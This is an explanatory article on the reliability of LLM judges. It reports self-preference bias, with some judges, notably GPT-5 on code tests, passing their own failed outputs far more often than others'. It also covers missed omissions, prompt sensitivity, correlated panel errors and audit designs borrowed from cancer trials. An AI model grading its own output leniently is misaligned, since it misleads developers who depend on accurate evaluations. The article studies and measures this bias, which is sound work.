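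A program supplied the correct verdicts on two of the three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as using no commas. The team also took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench, and the judge had to say whether the code passed each test. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and human-written criteria that often need judgement, so the team used the majority vote of five of the judges, one from each family, as the reference.

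| Judge | IFEval ratio (95% interval) | LiveCodeBench ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) | 1.54 (1.38 to 1.73) | 1.16 (1.14 to 1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.11) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02 to 1.14) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) | 1.10 (1.08 to 1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91 to 1.20) | 1.17 (1.14 to 1.20) | 0.80 (0.79 to 0.82) |
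| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.27) | 1.34 (1.30 to 1.38) | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.73) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.20) | 2.21 (2.03 to 2.42) | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (0.93 to 1.15) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | 1.06 (1.04 to 1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11 to 1.48) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) | 1.12 (1.07 to 1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81 to 1.85) | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) |
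| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48 to 2.53) | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) | 1.54 (1.44 to 1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88 to 1.44) | 1.71 (1.57 to 1.85) | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64 to 1.32) | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only those for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failed criteria, seven of which it marked as passed. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges significantly favoured their own code.

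The LiveCodeBench intervals are probably too narrow. The team resampled individual tests as if they were independent, but each problem has about 32 tests on average, and a model that misreads one problem can fail many of its tests.

### A ratio of 20 with 97% accuracy

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it also had by far the highest ratio. These two results are consistent given the counts.

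| Who wrote the code | Failed tests | Wrongly passed by GPT-5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 128 | 38.0% |
| Ten unrelated models | 17,722 | 252 | 1.4% |

The ten models' separate rates average 1.9%, and 38.0% is about 20 times that. GPT-5 made few mistakes of this kind, but a disproportionate share were on its own code. Its own failures were less than 2% of all the failed tests it judged, so missing more than a third of them barely lowered its accuracy.

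The effect on GPT-5's score is also smaller than one would expect from the ratio. The 128 tests are 2.3% of the 5,685, so wrongly passing them adds 2.3 points. That could change which of two models with similar scores ranks higher, but it would not make a model that is weak at programming look strong.

Some of the ratio comes from the kind of mistakes GPT-5 makes, because a strong model's bugs are often subtle, while a weak model's may be obvious to any judge. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet (3.1 to 12.8) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (6.5 to 39.0).

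Even those figures may not reflect favouritism alone, because GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when writing the code and when judging the code. Running the test would catch such a failure, so a developer should use a judge only for criteria that no program can check.

The team also asked nine of the judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, among the judges' own outputs, the ratio was 1.88 for those they labeled as theirs and 0.72 for those they did not. This would fit a bias caused by recognition, but the same pattern would appear if judges labeled whatever code looked correct to them as their own.

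### Criteria that need judgement

To measure how much the bias changes HealthBench scores, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the reference score from each judge's score, then removed the judge's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6.

Gemma's ratio was only 1.16, yet its score moved much further than GPT-5's did on LiveCodeBench. One reason is that failures were far more common, so a small difference in leniency added up. By the reference verdicts, Gemma failed 21,563 health criteria. As a judge, it marked 56% of them as passed, compared with 48% for unrelated models.

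A shift of this size can reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet is 6.1 points ahead of Gemma 3 4B in the reference scores. The Gemma judge underrated Claude by 6.9 points and also overrated itself, which put Gemma 11.7 points ahead.

The two Llama judges were harder on their own failures than on other models'. Every judge's family had a vote in the reference, which is a weakness. When the team excluded the GPT family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

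Judging one's own output raised the odds of overestimating it more for some criteria than for others. In a regression, this effect was 6.5 times as large for communication criteria as for criteria with no assigned theme, although the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. It was 2.2 times as large for emergency referrals, 2.1 times for global health and 1.5 times for complex responses. The effect was slightly larger (1.08 times) for negative criteria, which take points away for a fault, than for positive ones. The length of a criterion made no clear difference.

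The grading format mattered more. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they applied a rubric, and a single overall mark limited it about as well as the rubric did. But in *JudgmentBench*, pairwise choices recovered the quality order far better than rubric scores. A developer can use pairwise choices more safely when the judge is unrelated to both candidates. Combining several judges reduced self-preference under rubrics but did not remove it.

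### Judges that know which answer is better

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges favour their own answers because they cannot recognise quality. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended prompts. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10.

The team first tested competence with pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen of the twenty judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. It then measured bias with pairs no more than 0.25 points apart, where quality should give little reason to prefer either answer:

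bias = P(judge picks its own answer in both orders) − baseline.

The baseline is how often the judge picks a designated answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. It was also the most competent judge, getting 87% of the easy pairs right. Of the thirteen competent judges, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −22.9 points.

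These figures may still partly reflect a judge's general preferences. Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. This baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order changes, but not for a judge that favors long answers and also writes them, although Yang and colleagues intended it to remove such preferences. The equal-quality labels also depend on two models' scores, which matched human groupings on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

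To reduce the bias, the team had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of the five won overall. Across four models with high bias, this cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three averaged a reduction of less than 20%. Even LongCat's remaining bias, about 9 points, was above the team's 8-point threshold for calling a judge biased.

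Splitting a judgment into criteria helps only if the criterion scores determine the overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges score answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. On average, the criterion scores left about 55% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, ranging from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to 90% for one setup of DeepSeek-R1-32B. Scores on supposedly separate criteria, such as style and correctness, also rose and fell almost together. A developer can tie the overall verdict to the rubric by calculating it from the criterion scores with a fixed formula, but this does not make the judge treat the criteria separately.

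### Facts that are missing

A rubric can ask whether an output is complete, but LLM judges are poor at spotting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

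Eight judge designs read the notes and the transcripts. When the flawed note contained added or altered content, they scored it below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the flawed note was missing a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the designs were repeated with a Gemini judge and showed the same gap.

Telling a yes-or-no judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy did not solve the problem. The team's judge then flagged 40.3% of the notes with missing facts, up from 9.6%, but also 31.8% of the clean notes, up from 8.9%. Asking eight times, switching to scores and letting a program rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable detector either.

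Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to point to. They got better results by first listing the facts in the transcript, then checking the note for each one. Doing this in a series of separate model calls caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. Doing it in a single long prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions and failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

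A rubric should therefore name the facts an output must contain. Unlike "is complete", the criterion "records the clindamycin allergy" gives the judge something specific to look for. This requires someone to know in advance which facts matter. Without a list of those facts, a judge can favour the candidate that omits more, as in the earlier example of the AI scribe.

### How much the instruction decides

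The wording around a rubric can matter more than the choice of judge. *One note in three* (2026), an audit by the same team, examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from 142 consultations. One model proposed possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute them.

For a sample of 1,295 possible errors, the team repeated one judge's review with the same model, evidence and settings but a different instruction. The strict instruction was to reject a reported error if rejecting it was at all defensible, while the lenient one was to keep the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected.

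| Review | Errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review confirmed 902 errors that the strict one had rejected, and no verdict changed in the other direction. Changing the instruction moved the share by 69.7 points, compared with 8.4 points for changing the model.

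The instruction also changed how the scribes compared. The share of confirmed errors differed between scribes by a factor of 4.5 under the strict review and 1.2 under the lenient review, and two of the three scribes swapped places in the ranking. A developer that could choose the instruction after seeing both results could choose which product looked better.

Neither percentage is the true error rate. Two clinicians, working separately and without knowing the panel's verdicts, judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which supports the lenient standard. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they reviewed overall, so they may have tended to agree that a reported error was real.

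Judges can also be too insensitive to a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the criterion's meaning and keeping the answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. These judges were probably responding to a general impression of the answer.

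Rewording an instruction can change a judge's grades even when the meaning stays the same. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 25 judges graded 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. After allowing for each judge's own inconsistency, the rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

### What to lock before grading

A developer can reduce its own freedom to choose a favourable result by fixing these six things before it sees any scores.

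| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and what happens if the provider withdraws it | A dated version of GPT-5.5 instead of "the latest GPT" |
| Prompt | The full wording, including what to do in doubtful cases | "Fail the criterion if the evidence is unclear" |
| Rubric | Every criterion, the facts an output must contain, and who wrote them | "Records the clindamycin allergy" |
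| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits, order of answers and number of runs | Three runs, with the answers in both orders |
| Combining rule | The formula that turns criterion verdicts into a score | Pass if every safety criterion and 80% of the others pass |
| Invalid answers | The number of retries, and what counts if they fail | One retry, then a person grades the output |

Model versions matter because an update can change the verdicts in either direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, covers five updates. Agreement with the reference scores rose in two, fell in two and showed no clear change in one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 changed 27.3% of the top-ranked 30% of items. Two runs of GPT-5.5 differed on 18.2%, so about nine percentage points of the change came from the update.

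Some providers do not let a developer completely lock the version of the model used as a judge. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered dated versions to outside developers but Anthropic and Google did not, so judges running on Anthropic's or Google's models could change without notice. A developer can check for such changes by having the judge regrade the same stored outputs at regular intervals.

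An AI grader's verdicts can vary between identical runs even after its setup is locked. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, with its version fixed and its randomness setting at zero. A second identical run changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point. By comparison, one shortened instruction, which also dropped the request for reasoning, lowered the score by 4.09 points. The amount of variation also depends on the model version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that reruns changed about 5% of verdicts with one version of Claude Sonnet and about 15% with another. Most of this variation averages out in a ranking, but it remains in individual verdicts used as training data.

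A model's settings can change its self-preference bias. When Pombal and colleagues switched Claude Sonnet from its default setting to low reasoning effort, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56.

The rule for handling a judge's unreadable replies can change which candidate wins if one candidate causes more of them. Suppose two candidates each pass 80% of the outputs that the judge grades, but the judge gives an unreadable reply to 2% of candidate A's outputs and 10% of candidate B's. If unreadable replies count as failures, A wins by 78.4% to 72%. If they count as passes, B wins by 82% to 80.4%. Existing practice varies. The scribe audit treated an unreadable reply as a rejection of the reported error, which favours the scribe, while Feuer and colleagues counted it as no preference between the two answers.

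*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, scores such cases as zero. It also shows why the developer should record who wrote the rubric. Sabiá-4 turned the official answers into criteria, judged the responses and was also one of the 21 models tested. *BLUEX v2* acknowledges this overlap as a possible source of circularity. Locking a rubric like this would preserve any advantage its author had built into it.

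*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) is a good example of a locked evaluation. Before grading began, the researchers sealed the rubrics, judge settings, sample and order of submission in a file with a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later edit. They listed every change of plan with its date. They also allowed one retry for unreadable replies, after which only 27 of 129,770 remained unreadable. The experiment found that clearer rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

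## Several judges and how to settle disagreement

An endpoint committee has two reviewers read each file separately because one may notice what the other missed. The second reading adds little if both tend to miss the same things.

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of a candidate's failures, and an output passes only if both judges pass it. If their mistakes are unrelated, a failure gets past both of them 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, it gets past both 20% of the time, and the second judge adds nothing but cost. If both judges miss a share *m* of failures and their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

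*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.6, that is 13.6%. The second judge catches about a third of what the first missed, whereas an independent judge would catch four-fifths.

### The effective number of judges

Correlation also limits what a larger panel gains from averaging. If *n* judges make errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of judges has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the panel's average error is

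σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*] / *n*.

For independent judges, *r* is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*. A correlated panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*].

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 carry the information of 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges.

| Correlation of errors | Three judges | Five judges | Nine judges | Upper limit |
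|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The upper limit is 1/*r*, no matter how many judges the developer adds. The formula covers only random error, which averaging reduces. If every judge favours long answers, the average favours them just as much.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

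Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tests used short texts. In two of these, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers. Each test had 1,000 items.

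| Test | Average correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choice of explanation) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

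All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Using different model families helped little. On MNLI, pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The panel had only two same-family pairs, so this is weak evidence about families in general, but it does show that judges from different families can still make the same mistakes.

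Ambiguous items, where a judge may be marked wrong only because it disagrees with a narrow human majority, explain little of this result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. RewardBench has fixed correct answers, and it had the lowest effective number of the four tests. However, all four tests asked for a label or a choice, and judges may make less similar mistakes when they grade long answers or code.

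Changing the prompt did not help either. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the effective number almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

More judges add almost nothing at this level of correlation. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of short-text task and found that they were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes. The spread of the judges' answers on each item matched the spread of human opinion about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would.

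A developer can make a small panel more accurate by choosing judges for their differences as well as their individual accuracy. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. But a more diverse panel can also be less accurate. In a four-judge example they constructed, diversity rose by 14% while the panel's squared error rose by 25%.

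Adding judges may not help when they make the same mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study by Gershon and colleagues of a decision-support system for paediatric care. The AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of several models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did. With a pass-or-fail prompt, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so no vote among them would have stopped most of those answers.

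In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), judges from four companies all erred toward leniency. On 50 answers, they were 14 to 32 percentage points more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so the size of the gap depends partly on which clinician is used as the standard.

Models also resemble one another when they make clinical decisions themselves. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), pairs of models chose the same action in 60% to 92% of 50 cases. Pairs of physicians agreed in 38% to 82% of cases, and model-physician pairs in 28% to 76%.

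*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) did not find this pattern. Its three commercial judges disagreed with one another and with physicians, even when they scored the same answers against the same rubric. Each judge matched physicians' preferences on some tasks but not others, and those tasks differed between judges. The study also found no systematic self-preference. A panel benefits more from judges like these, so a developer should measure how correlated the judges are on its own task before deciding how many to pay for.

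### When a panel still helps

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for mixed panels. They combined three small models from different families, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4 as a single judge. On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators with a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

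Most of that improvement came from dropping GPT-4. Each small judge scored between 0.73 and 0.75 alone, so combining them added little. GPT-4's own score rose to 0.73 when the team told it not to overthink. The panel's clearer advantage was consistency across candidates. On one dataset, its error in estimating a candidate's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. The team worked at Cohere, which makes Command R and some of the candidate models.

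These findings are compatible with Kohli's. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy individually. The panel reached 72.0%, well above that average but no better than the best judge. Finding the best judge requires reference labels. A developer without them can use a panel to avoid relying on a poor judge.

Panels can also reduce self-preference. As described earlier, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed programming tests about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues recalculated this ratio using the majority vote of five judges, one from each family.

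| Who wrote the code | Ratio when the writer judges alone | Ratio with the five-judge vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so its bias probably does not explain all of the remaining 4.18. The panel was most lenient towards the models that were better at programming and least lenient towards Llama and Gemma, perhaps because of the subtler bugs mentioned earlier. On IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, no individual change was statistically significant.

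The judges also shared some of their mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that all twelve models had failed, where the right verdict is always "fail". The five judges still agreed more than chance would predict. This means they tended to pass the same failures, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

The team credits the improvement mainly to including accurate judges, but its regression does not establish this. The regression found that panels with more accurate members had a higher average of the members' separate ratios. It did not predict the ratio of their combined vote.

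### Rules for settling disagreement

The rule for combining verdicts affects both the number of mistakes and how much a judge can favor a candidate it is related to. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, and each misses 20% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of good outputs. One judge is related to candidate A and misses 40% of A's failures instead. No judge is related to candidate B.

| Rule | A's failures missed | B's failures missed | Good outputs wrongly failed |
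|---|---|---|---|
| Related judge decides alone | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 16.8% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Third judge called only on a split | 16.8% | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Output passes only if all three pass it | 1.6% | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Correlated mistakes would move the last three rows back towards the results of a single judge.

A majority vote gives the wrong label when only a minority of judges are right. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three judges labelled conversations in which simulated emergency patients pressed a model for care. One label meant that the model had avoided the issue. Two clinicians gave that label to 5.3% and 10.5% of 95 conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three judges, gave it to 7.4%. The other two judges never used it, so the majority vote never assigned it. A developer who saw only the combined result would conclude that the model never avoided the issue.

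More elaborate ways of counting votes do not solve this. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, and also tried a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

A unanimity rule accepts an output only if every judge does. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses this rule for model-written database queries. It suits cases where accepting a bad output does much more harm than rejecting a good one. In the example above, the rule rejects more than a quarter of the good outputs, which would make it a poor basis for ranking candidates. It also accepts a faulty output when all the judges overlook the same fault.

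Calling a third judge only when the first two disagree saves money and gives the same verdicts as always calling three, unless the third judge sees the earlier verdicts or the developer lets it overrule both. If the first two agree, they already form a majority, so a third vote could not change the result. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) tested the cheaper method on factual questions, with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as the first two judges and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the third. The method's agreement with the human majority was higher than any single judge's in all 16 combinations of candidate and dataset.

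That is a better result than Kohli's panel achieved, perhaps partly because Badshah and Sajjad gave their judges the correct answer. Judges without a reference answer may share the same gaps in knowledge. But as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, a mistake in a reference answer could mislead the whole panel.

Discussion among judges can bring out missed evidence, but it can also spread one judge's error. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that judges may converge on a wrong answer. A related judge could then influence the other judges' votes as well as casting its own. If discussion raised the correlation between three judges' errors from 0.4 to 0.7, the effective number of independent judges would fall from 1.7 to 1.3. The developer should therefore record each judge's verdict before any discussion, so that it can see which verdicts changed and in whose favour.

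There is little evidence that combining several AI judges is worth the extra effort. According to *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a trade report on a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, a multi-agent judge added complexity but was no better than the best single judge.

Referring split decisions to a human adds a reviewer whose mistakes may differ from the models', but the human never sees an error that all the judges share. In the two-judge example at the start of this section, with a correlation of 0.6, the judges split on 12.8% of the failures and both pass another 13.6%. A person who decided every split correctly would still leave that 13.6% uncorrected, which is more than half of the failures that at least one judge passed.

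A larger panel splits more often, which exposes more errors but leaves more items for a human referee to read. Kohli's nine judges split on 681 of the 1,000 MNLI items. A perfect referee who read all 681 would have corrected about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors, so only a random check of items they agreed on could have found them.

### Who sits on the panel

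Averaging scores across judges dilutes a judge's bias toward a related model but doesn't remove it. If one judge in a panel of four gives a related model 8 points more than the other judges do, the model's average rises by 2 points. With eight judges, it would rise by 1 point.

The choice of judges can change many individual results. *Who Judges Matters* compared different panels with a reference panel of one judge from each of four model families. Panels with one judge related to a candidate gave a different outcome in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. Removing one family from the reference panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. These figures count every changed outcome, whether or not family bias caused it, and the reference panel's outcomes are not necessarily correct.

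A developer can offset family bias by giving every candidate one judge from its own model family, but this works only if those judges are all equally biased. In the same study, the Llama judge favoured its family by 3.4 points and the Gemma judge by 8.4. If four judges score each candidate and the developer averages the scores, Llama gains 0.85 points and Gemma gains 2.1, which gives Gemma a 1.25-point advantage over Llama from bias alone. That is larger than the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 in May 2026, which was 1.09 points, although that benchmark measures a somewhat different quantity.

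Subtracting the measured biases would be unreliable because they vary with the judges and prompts. When the researchers repeated the grading with smaller judges on 66 prompts, the bias was 11.5 points for Gemma and 3.1 for Llama. With those biases, the "one relative each" design would leave a gap of 2.1 points.

This design also disadvantages a candidate when no judge comes from its model family. In the experiment by Verga and colleagues, the GPT, Claude and Command R candidates each had a judge from their own family on the panel, but the Mistral candidates did not. A new company's model would often lack one too.

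The alternative is to leave judges related to a candidate out of that candidate's panel, but then different judges grade different candidates. Suppose the Gemma judge scores every candidate 6 points higher than the Llama judge does. The Gemma judge grades the Llama candidate, the Llama judge grades the Gemma candidate, and two other judges grade both. The Llama candidate's average across its three judges is then 2 points higher, even if the two candidates are equally good.

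The developer can avoid this by excluding any judge related to either candidate, so that the same two remaining judges grade both. This loses less information than it seems to, because judges' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.4, going from four judges to two reduces the effective number of independent judges from 1.8 to 1.4.

When there are many candidates, excluding every judge related to any of them may leave no judges. The developer can then compare candidates in pairs, using only judges unrelated to either candidate, and build a ranking from the results. A judge's general strictness does not matter in a pairwise choice because it applies to both answers.

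Excluding relatives is the better design when enough competent judges remain, because it does not depend on different judges having equal biases. It still leaves judges from other families that make the same mistakes as a candidate, so the developer should compare their errors as described earlier. If removing one judge changes the winner, the developer should report that along with the result.

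## Human audits and corrected scores

A panel's votes cannot reveal a mistake that all its judges share, so an outside evaluator has to grade some of the outputs again. For tasks without an answer key, that evaluator is usually a person, and people can grade only a sample. Cancer trials have a similar problem with tumour scans, and statisticians have worked out how re-reading a sample of scans can show whether the original readers favoured one treatment.

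### Why cancer trials began to audit samples

The endpoint in many cancer trials is progression-free survival, the time from random assignment until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* (Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard criteria for progression. Doctors choose several tumours and track their combined diameter on repeated scans. The cancer counts as having progressed if the total grows by 20% from its lowest value, a new tumour appears or the other tumours have clearly grown. Two readers may choose different tumours, and in some studies they disagreed about the timing of progression in half of the cases.

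The side effects of cancer drugs often reveal which treatment a patient is taking. A site investigator who believes in the new drug might therefore report progression late in patients who take it and early in the others. To guard against this, sponsors often pay blinded radiologists outside the hospitals to reread every scan. This can cost as much as $4 million to $5 million in a large trial, according to Stone and colleagues.

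A full central review can also introduce bias. When a site reports progression, the patient usually leaves the study and the scans stop. If the central reader sees no progression yet, the central analysis has to stop following that patient. Amit, Bushnell and colleagues (2009), in *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoint*, point out that such patients are likely to progress sooner than those who remain. Losing more of them from one treatment group than from the other can distort the comparison.

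Full reviews have also rarely changed a trial's result. A drug-industry working group compared 23 trials and found that the hazard ratios from sites and central readers differed by about 2% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The industry had an interest in cheaper trials, but later research had similar results. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* covers 12 trials with 4,915 participants, in which site and central readings rarely led to different conclusions.

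Sites and central readers can disagree about many patients and still find a similar treatment effect. Sargent's slides for a 2009 expert panel, *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoints*, give the example of E2100, a breast cancer trial. Central readers disagreed with the sites on 36% of patients, but two central readers also disagreed with each other on 34%. Both sets of readings showed a large benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.42 from the sites and 0.48 from the central readers.

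### Comparing disagreements between treatment groups

Two research groups published audit methods in 2011. The first, by Ohad Amit of GlaxoSmithKline and the industry working group, looks for differential error by comparing the direction of disagreements in each treatment group. Stone and colleagues define its two measures as follows:

early discrepancy rate = (cases where the site reports progression earlier than the central reader) / (all progressions the site reports)

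late discrepancy rate = (cases where the site reports progression later than the central reader) / (all disagreements about timing).

In a hypothetical audit of 200 patients, all of whom progressed according to both readers, the measures might look like this.

| | Standard treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients audited | 100 | 100 |
| Site reported progression earlier | 50 | 35 |
| Site reported progression later | 20 | 35 |
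| Early discrepancy rate | 50% | 35% |
| Late discrepancy rate | 20/70 = 29% | 35/70 = 50% |

The sites tend to report progression early under the standard treatment and late under the new one, which makes the new treatment look better. Counting disagreements doesn't reveal this bias, because the readers disagree about 70 patients in each group.

In 2009 Amit proposed considering a full central review if either rate differed between the groups by more than 10 percentage points. In his simulations, an audit with about 80 relevant events detected a true difference of 20 points 81% to 83% of the time. When there was no bias, the audit correctly supported the sites' readings 81% to 87% of the time. An audit of this size would therefore miss almost one in five trials with a 20-point bias, and more if the bias were smaller.

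The second method, by Lori Dodd of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and her colleagues, estimates the hazard ratio that a full central review would have produced. It combines the sites' readings of all patients with central readings of a sample and uses the correlation between the two to make the estimate more precise. The team tested it on E2100 by drawing 1,000 random samples from the completed central review.

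| The audit showed that the new treatment | 20% of patients audited | 50% of patients audited |
|---|---|---|
| Had some benefit | 89% of samples | 100% |
| Delayed progression by at least a month | 74% | 99.9% |
| Delayed progression by at least two months | 50% | 91% |

Auditing a fifth of the patients was usually enough to confirm that the drug worked, but not to confirm how well it worked. E2100 also had an unusually large treatment effect. Dodd's team advised a larger audit for a moderate effect, and for a small one, even a full review may fail to confirm the benefit. Dodd, Korn and colleagues later applied the method to five cancer trials in *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error* (2013).

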